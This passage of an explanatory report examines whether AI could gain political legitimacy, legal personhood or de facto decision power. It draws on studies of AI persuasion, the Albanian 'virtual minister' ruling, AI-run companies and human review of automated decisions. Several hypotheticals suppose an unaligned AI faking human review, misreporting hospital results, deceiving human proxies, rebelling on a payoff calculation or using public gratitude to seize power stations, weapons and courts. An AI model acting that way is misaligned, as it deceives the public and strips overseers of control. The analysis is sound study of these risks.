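A liar also risks exposure. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI corrected its false claims. Participants' belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. In a real campaign, an opponent would first have to find the same voters and get them to listen again.

Without such a correction, people may keep trusting an AI that misleads them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with an AI. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and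 the one that was always right 38%. Voters seldom learn which side was right about a tax or a treaty, even years later.

An honest AI also has to disclose that it is an AI and what it is trying to achieve. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their minds, so an AI can be open about its aim and still persuade people. The AI in the petition study had instructions to hide its aim, and an honest one might have collected fewer signatures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that a campaign also loses some goodwill when it discloses that it uses AI. A campaign that passed its chatbot off as a human volunteer would avoid that loss until someone found out.

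## Legitimacy from consent and legitimacy from results

After winning voters' support on election day, a government needs people to obey it every day, and it cannot afford to pay or threaten all of them. Suppose a city of a million people introduces a parking rule, and each person who refuses to accept it costs £100 a year in wardens and court time. The city pays £2 million a year if 2% refuse and £20 million if 20% do. Legitimacy makes governing cheaper because people who think the city has a right to make the rule mostly follow it without being forced to.

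### Why people obey

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority. Traditional authority rests on custom, as when villagers obey a chief because their grandparents obeyed his grandfather. Legal-rational authority rests on belief in properly made rules, as when people obey a tax inspector because of her office and will obey her successor too. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an extraordinary person, who has to keep succeeding. Weber's examples include the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance when floods or defeats suggested that heaven had abandoned him.

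In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham objected to treating legitimacy as only belief. On that view, he pointed out, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham thought power was legitimate if its holders follow the rules, people's shared beliefs can justify those rules, and people show their consent through actions such as voting. An AI that convinced everyone of its right to rule by falsifying its record would be legitimate in Weber's sense but not in Beetham's. Beetham's test is the better guide to whether people would still obey if they learned the truth, although belief is the better guide to whether they will obey today.

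Another political scientist, Fritz Scharpf, divided legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from how decisions are made, above all from the participation of those affected. Output legitimacy comes from how well decisions turn out. Engel explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the idea of output legitimacy helped defenders of the European Union, who could point to the common market when critics complained that voters had little direct control over the EU.

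The psychologist Tom Tyler collected some of the best-known evidence that procedure matters. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about how often they broke everyday laws, such as speed limits and bans on littering, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate broke fewer laws. Their belief in that legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than fear of getting caught did, though their own sense of right and wrong mattered most. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether officers and judges had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

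Tyler relied on what people said about themselves, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Randomised trials have given mixed results. In Queensland, drivers thought better of the police when officers at roadside breath tests followed a script designed to show fairness, but a similar trial in Scotland had the opposite effect.

People may also want a say mainly because it helps them get the result they prefer. In a laboratory experiment that Engel ran with two colleagues, participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. For a fee, they could replace a random choice of organisation with a vote. They paid more for voting systems that gave them more influence, and evaded less tax under those systems. But most also expected, correctly, that the other voters would pick organisations they liked. If politics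 works the same way, an AI that reliably chose what people wanted might lose little support by never asking them, although people agree much more easily on a charity than on a budget.

### How results turn into authority

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI to decide claims and has a person check each decision. Each check costs £20, and each mistake that gets through costs £1,000. If the AI is wrong on 5% of 10,000 claims, the checks cost £200,000 and prevent £500,000 of damage. A better version is wrong on only 1%, so the same checks prevent £100,000 of damage, and the manager sensibly stops them. After several good years, the office credits the AI and lets it decide housing claims too, although nobody has tested it on those. By then, the staff who could decide a claim without the AI have left, and nobody would notice if its error rate went back up to 5%.

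Office rules can speed this up, for example by requiring staff to justify in writing any departure from the AI's answer. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that machine outputs can gain authority through such rules and delegation, even if the machine doesn't understand its role.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how each decision that bypasses people weakens their ability to make the next one, until the lost skill is impractical to recover. In the simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions rather than on data. For only £10,000 a year, the welfare office could protect itself by rechecking 500 random claims. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 5%,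 the office would find about 25 mistakes instead of five. For this to work, it would need to keep a few people who could still decide a claim themselves.

The Bank of England has been through much of this process. In 1997 the government let it set interest rates, hoping that experts would control inflation better than ministers facing an election. For almost ten years inflation stayed within one percentage point of the target. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament also put the Bank in charge of supervising banks and insurers, partly because the previous supervisor had failed. The Bank eventually created £895 billion to buy bonds, and in 2021 a House of Lords committee complained that it had not explained these purchases well enough.

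Then inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%. That year, more people were dissatisfied with the Bank's work than satisfied, for the first time since its survey began in 1999. Liz Truss, campaigning to become prime minister, promised to review the Bank's mandate. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, to review its forecasting, and kept its independence.

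According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, central banks stay answerable because inflation is visible to everyone, legislators with staff economists can question the banks' leaders, and politicians can eventually replace those leaders. In Britain a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation, so the Bank of England could not hide its failure by changing the figures.

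### Do people accept decisions by AI?

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which 25% of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a German survey, only about 15% supported using AI in political decisions at all. Experiments are easier to interpret because they describe a particular decision and vary who makes it.

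Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read that a citizens' council had proposed the sites, and others that an AI had proposed them using technical data and information about local opinion. In both versions, human officials gave the final approval. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, which covered questions such as whether "people like me" could influence the decision. The two versions scored about the same on the fairness of the process, the likely results and acceptance of the decision.

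Few planning decisions involve a citizens' council, and the gap might have been smaller if the AI had been compared with an ordinary planning office. People's existing opinion of wind power was a much better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than the choice between council and AI. So a large part of what looks like output legitimacy may just be agreement with the policy.

The experiment did not test an AI deciding alone. Starke and Lünich had tested this in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), in which 572 people judged EU politicians, an AI, or the two working together. The politicians scored highest on input legitimacy. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, participants saw the AI as more legitimate when it supported the politicians and consistently saw it as illegitimate when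 it replaced them.

In surveys of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, summarised in The Living Library's *Democracy by algorithm*, respondents in both countries were more willing to let AI help members of parliament than to let it decide in their place. British respondents were especially opposed to letting it decide. In another experiment, on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, people rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement fairest and decisions by machine alone least fair.

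Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested three kinds of public decision on 4,250 participants. Giving reasons also made a decision seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had made it, and reasons specific to the case closed much of the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. AI may also help people accept a decision they dislike. Fulay and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system in which an AI interviewed people about their experiences of a policy issue and displayed the answers to others. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display regarded the decision as more legitimate, even though it went against their stated preference.

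In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about the benefits of using AI for routine government tasks trusted the government more, but were not reassured about control. After reading about the risks of handing decisions to AI, such as losing the ability to take them back, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less use of AI. Raising the stakes does not always change opinions, however. Lünich and colleagues told half their participants that energy supply was a matter of national security, and this made no detectable difference to how they judged the AI.

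Nearly all these participants read a short description of a decision that did not affect them. In one field experiment, researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans for paid online work and let either an algorithm or a human choose their tasks. Some workers got tasks they wanted and others did not. Having an algorithm choose the tasks did not change workers' support for AI in public policy. This counts against the idea that good experiences with AI quickly turn into political authority, but a few online tasks are a weak test of what ten years of good public services would do.

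### A claim that grows as checking gets harder

Rost calls good results the strongest case for letting AI govern, but argues that this case undermines itself. To credit a ruler with good results, people need a standard for judging them and a rough idea of what would have happened otherwise. An AI far more capable than its overseers would change so much that they could hardly tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict which statistics they would check and improve those, and it alone might be able to tell whether the statistics still measured what people care about. So the AI's claim to rule is strongest where its advantage over people is largest, which is also where people are least able to test the claim.

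If nobody outside can judge an AI's work, the usual safeguards of publishing its reasoning, questioning it and threatening to replace it all become much less useful. A secretive central bank, by contrast, can still face questions in parliament and lose its governor. Yet the more capable an AI becomes, the stronger the pressure to give it decisions for which it cannot bear responsibility. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls this the accountability-capability paradox.

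The argument is convincing for results that are slow or hard to see, but too pessimistic about the rest. People can count measles deaths without understanding how a vaccine works. Rost accepts something similar and suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge outcomes. Other AI systems could also check its work, which would help if they were honest and did not share its blind spots.

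Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even an AI with excellent results could face a legitimacy crisis. People want reasons they can follow, rules from someone they recognise as entitled to make them, and someone who must answer for mistakes. Without these, AI produces "governance by no one". Social media companies gave billions of people a way to publish, yet many users still asked why a handful of firms should decide what others could see. An appeals board could make those decisions fairer and still not show why the firms should be the ones making them.

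*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that these standards were made for human rulers and apply with less force to algorithms. That may be right as moral philosophy, but the public seems to apply them anyway. Engel adds that human brains are at least as opaque as language models, though people have had thousands of years of practice in dealing with one another. Of Abiri's three demands, giving reasons looks the easiest to meet, since a language model can write a clear letter to every claimant, but it is harder to ensure that the letter gives the real reasons.

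Answerability is harder still, because officials may hide political choices behind an AI and blame it when people object, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. Because it used schools' past results, it hurt strong pupils at weak schools. The government dropped it within days, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although people had chosen its rules. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI's legitimacy is brittle because it is borrowed from the institutions that use it. The Bank of England survived a much longer failure, perhaps because it had a mandate from Parliament and a governor who could be summoned to explain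 himself.

Better information also does not settle the choice between values. An AI may correctly predict that a new road will save 50,000 commuters ten minutes a day and displace 40 families, but that prediction does not determine whether the road should be built. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that the ability to detect more problems does not give anyone the right to decide which ones matter.

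### Whether good results are enough to rule

President Suharto ruled Indonesia for about three decades, during which the economy grew by roughly 7% a year. In 1998 it shrank by about 13%, and he resigned that May after riots and mass protests. Greece lost around a quarter of its output after 2008. Greeks voted out one government after another but kept holding elections. The comparison is rough, because Suharto also relied on the army and Greece had help from the rest of Europe. Still, it suggests that input legitimacy is useful in a crisis because it lets people punish a ruler without overturning the whole system.

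A very capable AI would fail less often, but it would still have bad luck. If it had a 2% chance each year of a disaster that people blamed on it, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 45%. An AI's rule would therefore be fragile over a few decades if it rested on results alone.

But an AI might not need legitimacy for that long. Suharto had 30 years to place allies throughout the army and civil service. An unaligned AI could use ten years of public gratitude to gain control of power stations, weapons or the courts. By the time its results disappointed people, it might no longer depend on their consent.

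### Who measures the results

Money can buy some output legitimacy because it can buy results. In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built his workers a model town near Chicago with parks, running water and decent houses. Residents had almost no say in how his company ran it. When the company cut wages in the depression of 1893 but left rents unchanged, the workers went on strike. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the housing. Pullman's tenants did not accept that he had a right to govern them just because he had provided good living conditions.

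AI can also earn legitimacy through results, though at present people seem to grant it mainly to AI that works under human officials. This helps an honest AI that accepts oversight. Human review slows its decisions, but its users gain acceptance that a rival acting alone would not get. The rival could try to gain the same acceptance by faking human review or public support.

An honest AI is at a disadvantage when AI systems report on their own performance. Suppose two systems each run half of a country's hospitals. The honest one cuts avoidable deaths by 10% and reports that figure accurately. The other cuts them by 5% but reports 20% by choosing which deaths count as avoidable. A public that sees only the reports will want the second system in every hospital. An honest AI also has to disclose its mistakes, and Engel notes that transparency can damage trust by making occasional errors widely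 known.

False figures are easiest to catch when people can compare them with other evidence. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics office, which then reported implausibly low inflation. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that they were rising more than twice as fast as the official index. Shoppers could also see that prices were rising faster than reported. The president still won re-election easily in 2011, when the economy was growing fast, so people may tolerate false statistics while they feel well off.

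A separate office that counts the deaths, as Britain's statisticians count inflation, would remove most of the second hospital system's advantage. Such an office can measure deaths and prices, but not disasters that never happened. If both systems say they prevented a pandemic, the honest one has to say how unsure it is, while its rival can claim to have saved a million lives.

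## Laws that reserve office, votes and legal standing for humans

Laws almost everywhere let only humans vote and hold public office, so an AI could not stand for parliament however well it ran the country's hospitals. In the United States, an AI system cannot own the computer it runs on. An AI that earned a billion dollars would still need a person or a company to hold the bank account. Unlike public opinion, these barriers apply no matter how capable or popular an AI is.

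### What the law reserves

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and sue, and must pay taxes and answer for the harm it causes. Legal persons need not be human. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) traces company personhood to the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and notes that some rivers, lagoons and orangutans now have a form of legal personhood. Brakel calls this "thin" personhood, in contrast to the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes political rights. American companies are somewhere in between, since the *Citizens United* decision on election spending rested on freedom of speech.

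Public office gives its holder the power to make decisions that bind others. Eligibility rules usually imply, rather than state, that the holder must be human. A member of the US House of Representatives, for example, must be at least 25 years old and have been a citizen for seven years.

A single vote gives its holder almost no power, but voters together choose officials and, through them, can change the rules on personhood and office. Voting is also harder to open to AI than personhood or office, because AI systems are so easy to copy.

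### Copied voters

"One person, one vote" works because nobody can mass-produce people. As Brakel points out, a company can copy an AI model a million times overnight, and all the copies will have much the same preferences. If a country with 50 million voters also gave every AI system a vote, a company running just over 50 million copies could decide every election. If each copy cost $1 to run for long enough to vote, the total would be about $50 million, less than crypto groups spent on their failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

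Something similar has already happened with companies. In 2018, Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property vote in a referendum, and one property manager cast 31 votes through different companies. The city later changed its rules.

A legislature could allow one vote per model instead of one per copy, but a developer could then train thousands of slightly different models. It could instead reserve 5% of the vote for all AI systems together, but whoever ran the most copies would control that 5%, which is enough to decide many close elections. Copying causes less trouble for office and property, because a city has one mayor however many copies of a candidate exist, and a million copies that share a bank account have no more money than one.

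Alexander and Caviola argue in AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) that legislatures should not yet rule out all legal status for AI, but they think a ban on AI voting alone would be better targeted. They also suggest that taking part in elections might bring AI agents closer to human civic norms. Even if it did, a company with 50 million AI voters would decide every election.

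### The American bans

Idaho passed the first state ban on AI personhood in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The short statute denies personhood to AI, environmental entities, animals and inanimate objects, and the public debate was mostly about the environment and animal rights. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Tennessee has since enacted a ban, and legislators have introduced bills in 12 states in all.

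The newer bills focus on AI. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare that AI systems are not sentient and list things they may not do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. Some sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, says that only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be human.

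The four laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights in those states before. According to Alexander and Caviola, they mainly restrict judges. American judges can extend the law when they decide new cases, so a judge might one day have treated an AI as a party to a contract it had negotiated. In Idaho a judge can no longer do that, and anyone who wants AI to have rights has to persuade the legislature.

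No other state appears to have joined the four since September 2026. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) still counted "at least four" in November. They think the situation is unstable, partly because Delaware is considering a law that would let AI run companies.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website. Newspapers around the world reported that Albania had appointed the first AI minister.

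President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and his cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the disputed passages made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" Diella, but gave Diella itself no duties.

Thirty-nine legislators from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul those passages. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the Constitution nor any law, and that this bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request.

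Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the Constitutional Court's announcement. The judges called the question new and laid down the principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They then considered three parts of the Constitution that might have allowed them to review the decrees, and found that none did.

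The court can strike down general rules, but these passages were addressed only to the prime minister. It can also settle disputes between branches of government over their powers. Only a body that is party to such a dispute, or directly harmed by it, may bring the case, and the judges found that the 39 legislators were neither. Finally, the court can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

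The court published its full reasons on 9 November. In the excerpts quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges describe Diella as a program that officials use to process data on public tenders, with no legal capacity or rights. They add that it is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, finances or legal responsibility of its own. Aleksi (2026), in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, reports that the court also found that the prime minister has the power to create such a platform. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the contested passages as unconstitutional.

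The majority could leave the decrees in force because, on its reading, they had not given Diella any power. Decrees that handed a minister's powers to a program would have broken the court's own principle. The government can therefore go on calling Diella a minister. It is a little odd that a title with no legal content was safer from challenge than a real appointment would have been. If Rama had named a human who was too young for the job, the court could have disqualified that person.

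The ruling's principle may matter more than its result, because a company that loses a tender can now argue that the award is invalid if no official with the legal power to make it did so. But the judges did not examine how much officials rely on Diella's analysis, and the ruling does not stop officials from approving whatever Diella recommends.

### Whether AI should have rights

Hoel and Aguirre distinguish natural personhood, which humans have because of what they are, from "juristic" personhood, which companies have because it is useful. They argue that natural personhood requires a conscious self that lasts over time and can be happy or suffer. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not have the right kind of consciousness, because a leading AI system works more like a swarm of copies than like one continuing person.

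They object to the second route because it would give AIs power. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, writes that granting rights inherently means losing control, because rights exist to protect their holders from control. An AI that could own property could also pay lawyers and lobbyists to win it more rights, and people would sympathise with it more readily than with a company. The history of companies partly supports this fear. American companies have gained many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on elections. But one right does not always lead to the rest, as companies still cannot vote for a national parliament four centuries after the Dutch East India Company was founded.

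The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think that advanced AI would be safer if it had the rights to own property and make contracts. The law could then hold AI systems to account, since a court can fine an AI only if it owns something. A fine or the loss of access to compute might influence an AI with its own goals, even if it felt no fear. Contracts would also give the AI something to gain from peaceful trade.

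Suppose an AI values complete control at 1,000 and has a 10% chance of getting it by rebelling, with nothing if it fails. Rebellion is worth 100 to it on average. If the AI can own nothing, obedience is worth zero and it rebels, but if it can earn 150 through contracts, it obeys. If its chance of success rises to 20%, rebellion is worth 200 and it rebels despite the contracts. Rights therefore make people safer while the AI is fairly weak, but the income from them might help it become stronger. The argument applies mainly to unaligned AI, because an aligned AI works for people who already have property and can sign contracts, so it gains little from rights of its own.

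Brakel doubts that penalties would work, because nobody knows whether the threat of a shutdown would deter an AI the way prison deters a person. A developer could also assign its riskiest decisions to an AI that is a separate legal person with few assets, and let that AI go bankrupt if the decisions went wrong. A law could reduce this risk by requiring every such AI to carry insurance, as drivers must, and by keeping developers liable as well.

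Alexander and Caviola argue for keeping open the option of legal personhood for AI, though they think it is probably unwarranted for today's language models. Researchers disagree about whether AI can be conscious, so a legislature that declares it impossible may be wrong, and laws are often hard to repeal. Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrow bans, on AI voting or on marriage between people and AI, and small trials of limited legal status.

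A state that bans AI personhood and later regrets it can repeal the ban by a majority vote of its legislators, but a state that grants personhood too early will have to take property and legal standing away from AI systems that can sue to keep them. Because a ban is easier to reverse, this favours banning first, at least while AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. If some of them are conscious, a ban could deny protection to beings that cannot vote against it.

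Another worry, raised by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among others, is that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that American law constantly balances one right against another. They distinguish between deleting a system and suspending it while storing its current state and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Deletion might violate an AI's right to go on existing, but suspension can be reversed, and they argue that the law would permit it in almost every case where safety required it. Rights might even make suspension easier in practice, since an AI that expected fair treatment would have less reason to resist.

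They do not recommend building AI that deserves such rights, and present their proposal as a fallback in case someone does. Their legal argument is persuasive for one machine. But if a million copies were each entitled to a one-hour hearing, 500 judges working 2,000 hours a year would need a year to hear them all. A court could suspend all the copies first and hold the hearings later, or treat them as one person, but the law would have to settle this before an emergency.

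### Companies without human managers

An AI doesn't need legal personhood if it can run a company, which already has it. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses the stock and hires staff. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft law that would go further and let an AI agent be the legally recognised manager of a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company. Such a company could sign contracts, own property and be taken to court, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026).

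The plan still requires one human, according to the full headline of Cawley (2026), *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, and the companies would operate as a test under state supervision. But the draft would exempt many of the records the companies file from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, so the public might struggle to find out how the test went. No legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November 2026. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, had already written to Delaware's governor about it in October to ask for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

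The existing state bans stop an AI from being a legal person, but they do not settle whether an AI may direct a company, which is a legal person. American courts normally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to decide who may manage it. A Delaware company with an AI manager could therefore probably do business in Idaho, where the AI itself has no legal standing. Delaware's rules matter far outside the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies.

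Hoel fears that an AI would inherit all the rights of the company it ran, including the right to fund super PACs. The earlier evidence on campaign spending suggests that this funding would win few votes in a presidential race but could matter more in contests that few people follow. The benefits of replacing human directors are also unclear. The law review article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* supports AI directors only if they create more value than AI used as a tool. A company with a human director who consults an AI may get most of the benefit and still have someone to answer for mistakes.

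Other countries could open the same route. President Javier Milei of Argentina sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a category of company operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Milei has acknowledged risks in letting AI use its own judgement in unpredictable settings. AI-run companies would need only one permissive country in which to register, although other countries could refuse to let them open bank accounts or own land.

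Companies can also seek protection for an AI's words without claiming that the AI has rights. When the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the chatbot company Character.AI over his death, the company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, reports that in May 2025 the judge did not accept this argument, but that OpenAI has since used a free-speech defence in a similar case. If a higher court agreed with the companies, governments would find it harder to regulate AI speech, even in states that had banned AI personhood.

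### Repeal and human proxies

Legislators can repeal a ban as easily as they passed it. Constitutional rules on voting and office usually last longer, because changing them takes more than a simple majority. For now, public opinion protects both. In a June 2026 poll cited by Brakel, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights. But opinion can change, as Parliament's did on the oath that had kept Lionel de Rothschild out of the House of Commons.

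An AI could use a human proxy without any change in the law. It could pay someone £50,000 a year to hold £10 million in her own name and invest it as instructed. She would be strongly tempted to keep the money, because it would legally be hers and the AI could not sue. The AI could spread the money among 100 proxies so that each could keep only £100,000, but it would then have to pay and watch 100 people. A ban on AI personhood therefore makes it more expensive for an unaligned AI to use its wealth, even if the ban cannot stop the AI from earning any.

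An aligned AI does not have this problem. The people it serves can own the property, cast the votes and stand for office themselves, and it does not mind that they keep the gains. Legal standing is therefore one source of influence for which honesty and human oversight are an advantage, as long as the law stays in force. The advantage matters most if money is a poor substitute for legal standing and office.

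The advantage shrinks if the proxies don't know whom they are working for. Someone who believes her employer is an ordinary investment firm, with lawyers who could take her to court, has much less reason to steal the money. An unaligned AI can deceive her this way, but an honest one has to tell her it is an AI. Many countries already require companies to name the people who ultimately control them, mainly to catch money launderers. Such a rule would expose an AI behind a company only if someone checked that the people named were really making the decisions.

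## When people hold office and AI makes the decisions

Even if the law reserves public office for humans, an AI can still make the decisions, because a minister can sign whatever it drafts. A minister who signs every time is a figurehead, a person who formally holds an office while someone or something else makes its decisions.

### How an official becomes a figurehead

Suppose a planning officer gets an AI that recommends approving or refusing each application. On her own she is right 90% of the time, and the AI is right 97% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right in 78% of the cases where they disagree. She therefore does better to follow the AI's recommendation unless she has information about the site that it lacks.

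Checking also takes time. If checking an application properly takes 40 minutes, checking 20 a day would take more than 13 hours. People are most likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else on their minds, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

Overruling the AI is also risky for the official. People will blame her if she overrules it and is wrong, but they will blame the system if she follows it and it is wrong. Suppose the first kind of mistake is ten times as bad for her as the second. To protect herself, she should overrule the AI only when she is at least 91% sure that it is wrong. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. According to the public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say. A member of a civil-society organisation pointed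 out that the register cannot show the conditions they work in. They may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality staff check.

An official who leaves decisions to AI may also lose her skill at making them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

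The people around her adjust too. Builders order materials as soon as the AI's recommendation comes through, and the city now employs one planning officer, down from six. If she refused to sign, her colleagues would treat it as a fault in the system. Nobody has changed the law, and the AI may have been honest throughout. Yet she has made the kind of handover that raised an AI's influence from zero to about 55% under the earlier square-root formula.

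An office can also reach this point by design, and without AI. Australia's national disability insurance scheme pays for disability support. Guardian Australia (2025) reported that, according to an internal briefing, a computer program would generate recipients' support plans from mid-2026 and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The agency that runs the scheme replied that its assessments do not use AI and that trained staff will always approve the plans, according to latestpronewszone's *The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means* (2025).

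Both statements can be true, since someone can approve every plan without being able to change any. Barrett, in *AI in the NDIS*, cites reports that an official who thinks a budget is wrong can only ask for a fresh assessment, and calls such an official a witness rather than a decision-maker. In June 2026 the University of Technology Sydney criticised a bill that would let the agency automate even discretionary decisions, and also objected that the bill weakened the usual protections (UTS, 2026).

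### Who cancelled the humanities grants

A US court has ruled on a case in which officials with no legal power over grants used AI to help cancel them. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, funds scholarship and museums. Before 2025, outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council reviewed applications, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026). In April 2025 the agency cancelled most of its open grants. Members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to identify grants connected with diversity.

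The people involved disagreed about who had decided to cancel the grants. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, sent the letters. The plaintiffs say, in Just Security's *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), that two DOGE members emailed nearly 1,500 grantees themselves. McDonald then told staff that DOGE had written the letters and that he had not known how many grants he was ending. One of the two DOGE members, Nathan Cavanaugh, testified that the final decision belonged to agency heads, according to Good Morning America (2026).

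In May 2026 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" without any basis in statute, and that the cancellations also violated the Constitution. Albania's judges later set out a similar principle in the Diella case, but the American court had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony about who did what. If McDonald had read ChatGPT's list and signed it himself, the argument about authority would probably have failed, even if he had agreed with every line without checking, because the law did more to stop other people from using his powers than to make him use them carefully.

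### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Many governments rely on human review to keep automated decisions under control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. EU law restricts important decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes Britain's version of this rule except where sensitive personal data are involved. In American government, keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, thinks this safeguard deserves much closer scrutiny.

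*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policy documents with research on how reviewers behave. Most of the research suggested that people cannot do what the policies expect. Reviewers follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations can make people trust a system more even when it is wrong.

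Green also argues that required human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it doesn't affect sentences, and that if it does, judges need a better safeguard than a warning. Oversight also shifts the blame for bad decisions from the managers who bought the system to the front-line officials who approved them.

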